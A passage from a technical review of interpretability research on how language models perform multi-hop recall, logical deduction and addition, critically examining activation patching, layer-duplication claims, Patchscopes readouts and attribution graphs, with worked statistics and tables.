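Patching clean activations into the corrupted run gives a third difference, $D_{\text{restored}}$, and patching in the opposite direction gives $D_{\text{damaged}}$. The two scores are

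$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{D_{\text{restored}} - \tilde D}{D - \tilde D}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{D_{\text{damaged}} - \tilde D}{D - \tilde D}.$$

For example, suppose the clean difference is 4 and the corrupted one is −4. If patching some clean heads into the corrupted run raises the difference to 3, their sufficiency score is 7/8. If patching the corrupted versions of the same heads into the clean run lowers the difference to −2, their necessity score is 2/8. A lower score means that the heads are more necessary, because corrupting them moves the difference closer to its corrupted value.

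The researchers classed a head as a reading head if patching it at the changed words had a strong effect, and as a decision head if patching it at the token just before the decision did. For each role, they ranked the heads by average sufficiency and tested the best ones on new problems.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 30 decision heads for each role are about 3% of the model's 1,024 heads, and the sets partly overlap. Across the models tested, patching this share of heads for each role restored nearly all of the difference between clean and corrupted runs for selecting premises and rules, and about 60 to 85% for deciding when to stop. In Llama, a single head accounted for more than 30% of the difference when selecting a rule.

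The reading heads sit in earlier layers and restored much less, except for those that read the premise the model had just selected. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that many heads read the same information, so a few of them are not sufficient and are easy to replace. The method may also contribute to the difference. When a researcher patches the heads at a changed word, the word's token vector stays in the residual stream, and later heads can read it directly. But at the token just before a decision, the changed information can usually arrive only through attention heads. We would therefore expect a high score from patching all the heads at that token, so the informative result is that so few of them are enough.

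The connections between the heads are less certain than the heads themselves. When Nguyen and colleagues measured how one head affects another, they let all the components between the two change, whereas Wang and colleagues froze the other heads. Nguyen and colleagues therefore present the links in their circuit diagrams as dependencies that may pass through other heads or MLPs.

### The order of steps in multi-hop recall

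In these logic problems, the prompt supplies every fact. A question like the one about Dallas requires the model to recall the facts from training, and early studies examined whether it recalls them one hop at a time.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, gave LLaMA-2 models prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The singer, Stevie Wonder, is the intermediate value, which these studies call the bridge entity. For the first hop, the researchers applied the model's output matrix to the residual stream $x^l$ at the end of the song's title and read off the log probability of the first token of the singer's name:

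$$\text{EntRec}^{l} = \log \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x^{l})\big)_{\text{Stevie}}.$$

This score was higher for "Superstition" than for another song, such as "Thriller", in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. For the second hop, they changed the activations to raise the score and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened in about 60% of cases.

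The two effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. However, two independent effects with rates of 70% and 60% would coincide in 42% of cases, so the 40% average is not evidence that one hop leads to the other. The results varied widely by question type. For up to 23% of the 52 types, both effects appeared in more than 80% of cases. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second.

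In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers where each hop takes place. They used Patchscopes, which has the model describe one of its own activations. They took the residual stream from a question such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and substituted it for an "x" in a second prompt. That prompt contained short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, so the model continued by describing whatever the inserted vector represented. If the description mentioned John Lennon, they counted the bridge entity as decodable at that layer.

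They also tried to exclude shortcuts by dropping any question the model could still answer once they removed the song's title or the word "performer". The table gives the average layer at which each entity first became decodable in questions the model answered correctly. The last column covers an experiment on questions it answered wrongly.

| Model | Layers | Bridge entity, at the end of "Imagine" | Answer, at the last token | Wrong answers fixed by back-patching at the last token |
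|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 62% |

In every model, the bridge entity appeared first. The researchers also blocked attention from the last token to the end of the first hop, seven layers at a time. This test and readouts of the last token gave signs of information passing between the two positions in 78 to 97% of correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers. They concluded that early layers find John Lennon, middle layers carry the information to the last token, and later layers find Yoko Ono.

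If this account is right, a model may fail because it finds the bridge entity too late, when the few remaining layers may not store the second fact. To test this, Biran and colleagues copied an activation from a later layer into an earlier one at the same position and let the model continue. Across both positions, this back-patching corrected 32 to 66% of the answers that a model had got wrong even though it could recall both facts. The result fits the explanation, but the percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is, because a question counted as fixed if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs.

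### When the answer is decodable first

*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on multi-step reasoning, describes latent reasoning as a staged process in which intermediate results develop layer by layer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this description on questions with up to four hops. It again uses Patchscopes, comparing the first layer where the first bridge entity could be decoded at the question's subject with the first layer where the answer could be decoded at the last token. The table covers questions that Llama3-8B answered correctly and for which both entities could be decoded.

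| Hops | Questions | Answer decodable before the first bridge entity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37% | 32–43% |
| 3 | 185 | 46% | 39–53% |
| 4 | 116 | 70% | 61–77% |

According to the paper's discussion, two-hop questions show no inversion, but this holds only on average. In Llama3-8B, the first bridge entity of a two-hop question appears at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1. The answer comes before the first bridge entity on average only in Llama's four-hop questions, where the answer appears at layer 4.2 and the entity at layer 5.6. In the older GPT-J, the answer comes after the first bridge entity on average for every number of hops, although it sometimes comes before later bridge entities.

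A readout this early is prone to chance matches, because Patchscopes can produce nearly random text from early layers, and common names such as those of countries may turn up in it. Liu and colleagues filtered out the generated texts least related to the question. With the strictest filter across the whole dataset, the gap for Llama's four-hop questions shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2. A failed readout is also only weak evidence that the bridge entity is absent, so the model could be using it before Patchscopes can read it.

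Liu and colleagues propose that early MLPs recall many related facts at several positions at once, and that later attention heads extract the answer from them. A model might then recall a likely answer at the last token before it has worked through the intermediate steps. To test whether this early recall matters, they replaced single activations with ones from a run with noise added to the question's subject. In GPT-J, replacing early activations at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the right answer more than replacing those at the subject. In Llama3-8B, the effect was much weaker at the last tokens than at the subject. They counted inversions question by question in Llama, so the early answer often appears there but has little effect on the output. Similarly, Shalev Merin's country was readable, but the model did not use it.

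Some of these early answers may also come from shortcuts. Liu and colleagues required a model to answer the full question and each of its hops correctly, but did not apply Biran and colleagues' filter. Pan and colleagues report that models represent the bridge entity internally when they combine facts, but skip it on questions with a direct link between the first entity and the answer.

Interventions on heads give some support to the older picture. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) measured, over 100 cases, how much each attention head in GPT-2 Large affected the bridge entity and the answer. The heads that mainly affected the bridge entity tended to be in earlier layers than those that mainly affected the answer. Many heads affected both, so the two hops do not have separate sets of components.

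The evidence for the order of hops is therefore strongest for two-hop questions, where the average readouts and the head interventions agree. For longer questions, the early answers are a good reason not to assume that each hop has its own block of layers, but they don't show that a model finds the answer before the intermediate entities.

### Two accounts of addition

Researchers also disagree about how pretrained models add numbers. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) argues that models represent numbers as helices and add them using the Clock algorithm. A helix combines a part that grows with the number and parts that go round in circles. On a circle with a period of 10, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. Adding the angles gives 432 degrees, the same position as 72 degrees, which represents 2, the last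 digit of 12. The growing part and circles with other periods supply the rest of the answer.

A network does not store angles directly, but it can store their sines and cosines. To add two numbers on a circle, it then has to compute

$$\cos\big(\omega(a+b)\big) = \cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) - \sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b),$$

and the matching formula for the sine, where $\omega$ is the angle per unit. In the model that Kantamneni and Tegmark analysed most closely, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for $a+b$ at the last token. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 and a few attention heads then turn it into scores for the answer.

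Their main evidence is that the helix describes the activations well. At some layers, a nine-parameter helix for the sum fitted the last token's activations better than the 27 directions along which those activations varied most. They also report that this helix strongly affected the output and appeared in two other models, and they take this as compelling evidence that all three models use the Clock algorithm.

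*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) instead attributes arithmetic to a "bag of heuristics", in which many MLP neurons each respond to a simple numerical pattern and raise the scores of matching answers. For example, one neuron in layer 30 responds when the result matches the pattern 005 or lies between 4 and 6. The number tokens it promotes most are "5", "005" and "05", followed by apparently unrelated ones such as "948" and "891". No single neuron has to compute the sum. If some neurons promote results that end in 5 and others promote results between 120 and 130, their combined scores are highest for 125.

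The two accounts rest on different kinds of evidence, since one describes whole activation vectors and the other describes single neurons. They are also less opposed than they look. The rule "the result $s$ ends in 5" can itself be written as a sum of periodic functions,

$$\mathbf{1}[s \text{ ends in } 5] = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9}\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k\,(s-5)}{10}\Big),$$

which equals 1 if $s$ ends in 5 and 0 otherwise. Neurons that respond to last digits would therefore write periodic functions of the sum into the residual stream, while neurons that respond to ranges would supply the part that grows. A helix could fit the result well even if the model had never rotated anything.

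The periodic part shows that the model has combined the two numbers, because separate copies of $a$ and $b$ cannot add up to $\cos(\omega(a+b))$. But, as in Shalev Merin's tests, the combination need not be a sum. The product $\cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b)$ equals half of $\cos(\omega(a+b))$ plus half of $\cos(\omega(a-b))$, so a network that only multiplies the two copies would represent the sum and the difference equally. The Clock algorithm uses the product of the sines to cancel the difference. A good fit to the sum would therefore be more convincing with evidence that the difference is absent.

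An intervention could distinguish the accounts more directly. If the model uses rotation, we could turn the period-10 part of one number's representation by 36 degrees before the MLPs combine the numbers, and the last digit of the answer should change by one for any pair of numbers. If the model relies on separate heuristics, removing a neuron should mainly affect sums that match its pattern. A model could also show both effects, with many specialised neurons together carrying out an approximate rotation.

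Pan and colleagues describe evidence that models use higher-level heuristics for chains of several additions and subtractions. Models that answer without written steps often treat the operations as if order did not matter, and their accuracy collapses when the premises appear in random order.

In both accounts of addition, MLPs do most of the computation. Biran and colleagues also found that MLPs usually promoted the final answer more than attention did in two-hop questions. The two logic studies concentrated on attention heads, and Hong, Dikkala and colleagues found that MLPs other than the first had little effect when the question changed. That may be because their task mostly requires finding information in the prompt, which is what attention heads do. A search restricted to heads would probably miss much of the computation in recall and arithmetic.

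### One prompt format or a general ability

If the heads that Nguyen and colleagues found carry out deduction in general, removing them should impair performance on other deduction tasks but not on unrelated ones. To test this, the team zeroed the outputs of the top reading and decision heads for all three decisions, about 3% of each model's heads. On the team's own problems, this cut the share of correct reasoning steps to almost zero, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heads did much less harm.

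They then tested the models on ProofWriter and on ProntoQA, which uses invented words, as in "every numpus is a tumpus". The table gives the models' accuracy (in percent) with the numbered-rule notation after the removal, and how often their output still followed that format.

| Model | ProofWriter accuracy (chance 33) | Format still valid | ProntoQA accuracy (chance 50) | Format still valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
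| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.3 | 94.2 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.2 | 44.0 | 0.4 | 15.8 |
| phi-4 | 41.0 | 99.7 | 35.0 | 99.8 |

Llama and Microsoft's phi-4 still followed the format but no longer reasoned correctly. The two Qwen models often failed at both, so their drop in accuracy partly reflects a more general breakdown. Llama scored zero on ProntoQA because it kept writing steps until it reached the output limit and never gave an answer.

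In one output, phi-4 correctly noted that Rex is a jompus, but then cited the rule "Each numpus is fruity" to conclude that Rex is a numpus. It went on to cite the rules in numerical order and invented words such as "pmpus", though it still copied its conclusions correctly into the list of known facts. It had apparently lost the ability to find a rule that matched its premise, which is a problem of looking things up as much as of logic.

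Removing the heads also lowered scores on MMLU, a benchmark of general-knowledge questions, by less than on the logic tasks but not by a negligible amount. In Qwen3-8B and phi-4, removing the heads for just one decision did about as little harm as removing random heads, but in Llama and Qwen3-4B it did more. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the heads are important for deduction but not exclusive to it. They add that setting outputs to zero can disrupt a model more generally.

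Even a much smaller loss on MMLU would not show that the heads are specific to reasoning. The logic tasks require a model to search a long list of rules, whereas MMLU mostly tests recall. Heads that look up information in the prompt for any purpose would produce the same pattern of losses. A task with equally long lists that requires lookup but no inference would be a better comparison, but none of the four test sets includes one.

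The heads carry over to other wordings. When Nguyen and colleagues rewrote the notation as ordinary sentences, at least three of the top five heads stayed the same for all ten roles in Llama and for seven of the ten in Qwen3-8B. But the sentences kept the steps in the same order and still listed the known facts before each one, and they acknowledge that this result does not show that the heads would be the same in every format. They also looked for heads that follow the search strategy in the worked examples, such as exploring all the nearest conclusions before going deeper. The effects of these heads were weaker and less consistent across models and formats.

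Similar heads in different models are another sign of generality. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B come from different companies, yet both have the four families of heads that Hong, Dikkala and colleagues describe. The larger Gemma-2-27B, which they analysed only in part, has them too, along with heads that attend to the words "and" and "or". Some of its fact-processing heads bypass the decision heads and affect the output directly. These results suggest that pretrained models tend to develop similar heads for the same task, although their connections can differ.

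The logic studies have therefore localised individual steps, mainly the step of finding the rule or premise that matches something already in the prompt. These steps generalise beyond a single prompt template, since the same heads matter on ProofWriter and ProntoQA. A general ability to reason would also include deciding which steps to take and in what order, but the evidence of localisation is weakest for those decisions.

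## Claims that reasoning sits in particular layers

Some researchers look for reasoning in blocks of neighbouring layers instead of in individual heads. Panuganti (2026), in *CircuitProbe*, calls a block a reasoning circuit if a model does better on reasoning tests when it runs the block twice. This definition is much looser than that of a head-level circuit, because it doesn't require knowing what the block computes or which of its connections matter.

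Running a block of layers twice requires no training or new weights. For a block of layers $s$ to $e-1$, the model passes the residual stream through the block, passes the output through it again, and then continues with layer $e$. A developer's post, *I replicated David Ng's RYS method on consumer AMD GPUs* (2026), reports that duplicating layers 7 to 9 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B raised its score on a reasoning test from 76% to 94%. Finding such a block by trial and error takes hours of GPU time per model. CircuitProbe predicts its location from activation statistics in under five minutes.

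### What CircuitProbe measures

CircuitProbe runs a model on 10 to 50 short texts and records how much each layer changes the residual stream. It then gives every candidate block two scores:

$$S_{\text{stability}} = 1.5\,z_{\text{gradient}} + z_{\text{growth}} + t_{\text{transition}} + 0.5\,z_{\text{rank}},$$

$$S_{\text{anomaly}} = z_{\text{change}} + z_{\text{sim}} + z_{\text{var}} + z_{\text{rank}}.$$

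Most terms compare the block with the rest of the model, in standard deviations.

- The stability score is high if the layers in a block all change the stream by similar amounts ($z_{\text{gradient}}$), the variance grows at a typical rate ($z_{\text{growth}}$), and the layers just before the block make much larger changes ($t_{\text{transition}}$).
- The anomaly score is high if the block makes large changes ($z_{\text{change}}$), its output differs in direction from its input ($z_{\text{sim}}$), and its output varies a lot between texts ($z_{\text{var}}$).
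- Both scores reward changes that spread over many dimensions ($z_{\text{rank}}$).

CircuitProbe rescales its stability and anomaly scores to run from 0 to 1 and ranks each block by the higher of the two. In all nine models Panuganti examined, the block with the highest stability score was in roughly the first quarter of the layers, and the block with the highest anomaly score was at the very end.

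Some block always ranks highest on each score, so finding one of each type in every model is not evidence that two types of reasoning circuit exist. Neither formula refers to reasoning or to correct answers. In the model where Panuganti varied the calibration texts, the predicted early block started at the same layer whether or not the texts involved reasoning. Changing the language did not change the starting layers either. Panuganti concludes that reasoning circuits are fixed during pretraining, but the scores could also measure a general property of transformers that has little to do with reasoning.

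Panuganti reports neither a comparison with an untrained model nor a test that shuffles the statistics among the layers. The shuffling test would show how often a known block ranks highly by chance.

### A known block and a test of 17 questions

For Phi-4, Panuganti already had results from an earlier search over 42 configurations, which picked out layers 6 to 10. The stability score ranked this block sixth of 114 candidates. A random ranking would put it in the top six about 5% of the time, but neighbouring candidates share most of their layers, so a score only has to favour the right region to rank the block highly. Phi-4 is also not an independent test, because Panuganti developed the stability score after finding that the anomaly score ranked this block only 93rd.

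There is little evidence for the known block. Duplicating it raised Phi-4's reasoning score by 5.88 points, which is one question in 17. It also raised a mathematics score by 7.6 points.

Other results from the reasoning test fit the same number of questions. In Mistral-7B, duplicating layers 2 to 4 raised the score from 29.4% to 70.6%, and

$$\frac{5}{17} = 29.4\%, \qquad \frac{12}{17} = 70.6\%.$$

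The developer's jump from 76% to 94% likewise matches 13 and 16 right answers out of 17. Mistral's gain of seven answers is larger than chance would usually produce, with a $p$-value of about 0.04 in an exact test that treats the two runs as separate samples. However, this was the best of 12 configurations, so it could easily be luck.

That objection would be weaker if CircuitProbe had predicted the block in advance. Panuganti describes the block as the top prediction, but the paper's list of predictions gives layers 3 to 5 for Mistral. For Qwen2.5-7B, the list gives layers 6 to 10, but the block tested as the top prediction starts at layer 3. Duplicating that block left Qwen's reasoning score at 100%, so the test could not have shown an improvement.

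These differences matter because Panuganti also states that moving a block by a single layer removes the benefit. If so, a prediction two layers off would be useless, yet the paper counts it as a success. Panuganti's searches used starting points five layers apart, so they can't show how sharp the boundaries are.

### Gains in small models

The larger test has 250 questions, 100 of them from GSM8K. The other 150 cover causal judgement, logical deduction and dates. The table converts Panuganti's percentages into counts of correct answers.

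| Model | Parameters | Right answers, normal | Right answers, block duplicated | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5B | 100 | 106 | +2.4 |
| TinyLlama | 1.1B | 41 | 66 | +10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 150 | 151 | +0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3B | 123 | 135 | +4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.2B | 132 | 118 | −5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6B | 126 | 122 | −1.6 |

For the smallest Qwen model, the standard error of the difference between two separate samples would be

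$$\sqrt{\frac{0.400 \times 0.600}{250} + \frac{0.424 \times 0.576}{250}} \approx 0.044,$$

or 4.4 points, nearly twice the gain of 2.4. Both versions answered the same questions, so a paired test would be more sensitive, but it depends on how many answers changed in each direction, and Panuganti gives only totals. If six answers changed from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, a sign test would give $p = 0.03$. With seven improvements and one new error, it would already give 0.07.

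Only TinyLlama's gain is clearly larger than this kind of sampling error, at about 2.7 standard errors. The other changes, including both losses, are at most 1.3 standard errors. CircuitProbe ranked TinyLlama's best block fourth, so Panuganti must have tried several blocks on that model. If Panuganti picked the best block using the same questions that produced the 66 right answers, that score overstates the benefit.

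TinyLlama's starting score was also close to chance. Guessing would give about 35 right answers on the 50 yes-or-no causal questions and the 50 five-option deduction questions, and TinyLlama got 41 right on the whole test. The scoring gave credit whenever the expected answer appeared in the output, so a change in how the model wrote its answers could have raised the score without better reasoning.

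Panuganti suggests that duplicating a block improves Mistral's reasoning but disrupts broader skills, such as following instructions and formatting answers. However, all 250 questions test reasoning, so a block whose duplication lowers the score on them does not meet the paper's own definition of a reasoning circuit.

A better-controlled experiment found a similar pattern across model sizes. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, trained models that run a block of layers twice and compared each with a model trained the same way but without the repeated block. In a 0.8B-parameter model, the repeated block raised average accuracy on two mathematics tests from 44.2% to 48.3%, with a gain in all four training runs. They found no significant gain at 4B or 9B.

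Part of the gain came from finishing answers before the length limit. A rule that stops the reasoning early enough for the model to write an answer raised the ordinary 0.8B model to 54%, more than the repeated block did. When both versions used this rule, the one with the repeated block still scored 2.5 points higher with equal compute. So the extra pass can help a small model, but a higher score does not necessarily mean better inference.

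Other studies of repeated layers also give reason to doubt that the benefit is specific to reasoning. In *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026), the largest and most reliable gains were on knowledge-heavy multiple-choice tests. In *Layer Duplication in LLMs* (Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar, 2025), duplicating the first attention layers often improved performance across a range of language tasks. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) treats repeated layers as extra steps that refine the same hidden state, which could help with many tasks.

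The best location varies too. Sukthanker and Cameron report that the best blocks in *Training-Free Looped Transformers* were 45 to 60% of the way through the network. In *From Growing to Looping* (2026), where models learned to repeat one of six blocks late in training, the middle blocks were usually the strongest. CircuitProbe's early blocks are mostly closer to the input than these.

### Recall in early layers, reasoning in later ones

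Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, compared a model's activations on 30 recall questions with its activations on 30 reasoning questions. The abstract mentions three model families, but the experiments described use only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. The researchers conclude that layers 0 to 6 mainly support recall and layers 17 to 27 mainly support reasoning.

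Their own list of consistently specialised layers does not match this description. It contains only three reasoning layers (1, 2 and 18), and its recall layers include 17, 19 and 25.

The recall and reasoning questions also differ in ways other than whether they require reasoning. One recall question is "What is the capital of France?" Its reasoning counterpart states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. The second prompt is almost three times as long and already contains the answer. Other reasoning questions ask the model to work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from translated sentences. As with the question sets in Sahoo and colleagues' probing study, a difference in activations could come from the format.

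Fartale and colleagues recorded activations only at the last input token, where information from earlier tokens can arrive late, as it did in Shalev Merin's two-hop prompts. Their measurements therefore tend to place a computation in later layers than the ones that performed it.

The ablations give better evidence that recall and reasoning depend on partly different components. Disabling the layers, heads and neurons selected for reasoning lowered reasoning accuracy by 14% and recall by 3%. Disabling those selected for recall lowered recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%. There were only 30 questions of each kind, so the larger drops amount to four or five questions. The researchers also disabled components across the network at the same time, so the result doesn't show that the later layers were responsible.

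### Composition in the middle layers

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models*, instead locate abstract reasoning in the middle of the network. They ran models on ten GSM8K questions and reduced each attention head's output to a single number per generated token, the length of its output vector. For each pair of heads, they then estimated two quantities:

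- The composition score measures information that is available only from both heads together and stays that way at the next token.
- The preservation score measures information that each head carries on its own and continues to carry at the next token.

In Qwen3-8B-Base, composition was strongest relative to preservation in layers 11 to 23. But these scores use the lengths of vectors and ignore their directions, so they can't identify what information the heads combine. Two heads could score highly because they respond to the same change in the text.

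A separate probe tests for something more specific. The model reads short word patterns such as "cat dog dog cat", and a probe predicts the underlying rule, in this case ABBA. Zhang and colleagues trained the probe with one set of words and tested it with another, so it could not succeed by recognising words. They also gave it only what each layer adds to the residual stream,

$$\Delta_l = h_{l+1} - h_l,$$

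where $h_l$ is the stream entering layer $l$. This removes information that earlier layers had already written at that position, though an attention head can still bring in a result from another token. They report that the rule was easiest to read in internal layers. Recognising a repeated pattern is a kind of abstraction, but it does not require a chain of inferences.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whole layers by skipping a layer throughout generation, skipping it only while the model read the prompt, or subtracting its contribution from the input of one later layer. They measured the effect of the subtraction in two ways, at all positions and only at later ones. Changing the middle layers generally changed later layers' contributions the most, but these experiments did not measure whether the answers became wrong. Without the same measurements on text that needs no reasoning, the result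 shows only that later layers depend heavily on the middle ones.

In their ablations, removing the heads with the highest composition relative to preservation reduced GSM8K accuracy faster than removing preservation-oriented heads, and typically faster than removing random ones. This supports the ranking of heads, but they did not compare the effect on tasks outside mathematics and reasoning, so the heads could be necessary for producing any long, coherent answer. The location of the heads also varies between models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two kinds of head alternate across the intermediate layers, and in Gemma 3 12B the pattern is broad and noisy.

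### Why the locations differ

The layers that seem important can change with the scoring method, even when the model and questions stay the same. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time and tested models on MMLU. When they compared the probabilities of the answer options, only the earliest layers seemed to matter. When the model had to write its answer, removing middle and deep layers also substantially hurt performance. They attribute this to multi-step reasoning and long-range consistency, but small errors also have more chances to accumulate in a written answer.

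Several of these studies examined Qwen3-8B or its base version, which have 36 layers.

| Study | Test | Layers singled out |
|---|---|---|
| Panuganti | Activation statistics on short texts | 8 to 10 and 33 to 35 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Interactions between heads on GSM8K | 11 to 23 |
| Song and colleagues | GSM8K accuracy after removing one layer | 6, 23 and 35, among others |
| Sukthanker and Cameron | Running a block of nine layers twice, without training | No significant gain on GSM8K or MATH-500 |

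Skipping a layer and repeating it ask different questions about the same component. If a layer turns $x$ into $x + g(x)$, then skipping it leaves $x$, while running it twice gives

$$x + g(x) + g\big(x + g(x)\big) \approx x + 2g(x),$$

provided that $g$ changes little between the two passes. Skipping tests whether the model needs the layer's contribution, and repeating tests whether it benefits from roughly twice as much. A layer that prepares the input for all later layers could be indispensable and still do harm when repeated.

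The tasks differ as well. Song and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B depended mainly on shallow and middle layers for GSM8K. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) used layer skipping and found evidence that reasoning about images depends on late layers. Even a two-hop question involves at least two lookups and a transfer between tokens, and these steps can happen at different depths. Some disagreement is inevitable when researchers call all of this "reasoning" and look for one location.

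A shared test would have to use the same model, questions and scoring throughout, and both skip and repeat every block of layers of a given size. It would need reasoning questions with known intermediate values, and control questions of the same length and format that require only recall or copying. It would then measure how much more each change affects the reasoning questions than the controls. Patching the intermediate value at each token and layer could then distinguish where the model computes the value from where it only receives it.

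Researchers would also have to choose the best block on one set of questions and measure its effect on another. To detect a true gain of 2.4 points with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about

$$n \approx \frac{2.8^2 \times 0.15}{0.024^2} \approx 2{,}000$$

questions if repeating the block changed whether 15% of the answers were right. That is eight times as many as in Panuganti's larger test.

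## Attribution graphs in large language models

Scores for whole blocks of layers can't identify what those layers compute. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a much finer-grained method, which traces how individual features affect one another while a model processes a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. The second paper's introductory example is the Dallas question.

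### From MLPs to a graph

MLPs are hard to trace because a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. SAE features don't solve this, because one layer's features still affect the next layer's through the next MLP's nonlinear function. A transcoder replaces the MLP itself. It is trained to predict the MLP's output from its input using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) had already explored transcoders for circuit analysis.

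Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\,a^{k}.$$

Here $a^\ell$ holds the activations of layer $\ell$'s features, $\hat y^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training penalises prediction errors and active features. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active at each token.

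Replacing every MLP with its prediction gives a model made of readable parts, but a poor copy. In a smaller 18-layer model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original in only 50% of test cases. These were all tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so very easy tokens did not inflate the figure. To get closer to the original, the researchers build a separate version for each prompt:

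1. They run the original model and add an error term to each predicted MLP output, equal to whatever the transcoder missed.
2. They freeze the attention weights and the normalisation factors at their values from this run. The direct effect of one feature on another's input is then linear.
3. They compute these effects. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the total weight of the linear routes from $s$ to $t$, the edge between them is $A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$. The input to $t$ is the sum of its incoming edges.
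4. They prune the graph, keeping the features and edges that most influence the output. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%.
5. They label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.
6. They change a group of features in the original model and check whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

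Pruning has to count indirect influence too. The researchers take the absolute values of the edges and scale them so that each node's inputs sum to one. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the influence along paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I.$$

The error terms make the replacement model's output match the original model's exactly on the chosen prompt. This match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way, because the researchers built it in. That evidence has to come from the last step, in which the researchers change the original model.

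### The Dallas graph

In the graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group the researchers label "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals. Both routes lead to a "say Austin" group and to the output.

The researchers tested this by inhibiting one group of features at a time, setting them to a negative multiple of their usual values. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but left the Texas features largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" itself made the model give answers that weren't capitals. The state and the request for a capital therefore influence the answer through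 at least partly separate routes.

They then built a second graph for a prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found features for California. When they inhibited the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. This is much more specific evidence that the model uses the state to find the capital than patching a whole activation would give. Swaps that replaced Texas with a place that isn't a US state needed stronger injections.

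Swapping the Texas features for California features does not fully separate the state from its capital. Lindsey and colleagues found that the Texas features promote "Austin" directly as well as through the "say Austin" group, so the California features may also have carried some information about Sacramento. Still, the model did not give a capital without the "say a capital" features, so the state features alone were probably not enough.

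The graph also contains direct positive edges from the Dallas features to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that genuine two-step reasoning coexists with a shortcut in the same forward pass. A test that classifies each answer as either reasoned or memorised would miss this. In the swap, the direct edges did not keep the answer at "Austin" once California replaced Texas, which gives some idea of the shortcut's strength. But the researchers pushed the Texas features below zero, so the result doesn't measure how much each route normally contributes.

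### Addition and rhyme

In the attribution graph for 36+59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found one pathway that estimates the sum at around 92 and another that works out its last digit. The second uses "lookup table" features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Together, the pathways give 95. This mechanism broadly agrees with the "bag of heuristics" account of how models add, and Ameisen and colleagues regard their features as consistent with the competing Clock account as well. When prompted to explain its answer, the model generated an explanation that involved carrying the one, which is not what the graph shows.

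There is a simple reason why the model needs an intermediate step here. If a feature reads only copies of two numbers, its input has the form $u(a)+v(b)$, and

$$\big[u(1)+v(4)\big] + \big[u(2)+v(3)\big] = \big[u(1)+v(3)\big] + \big[u(2)+v(4)\big].$$

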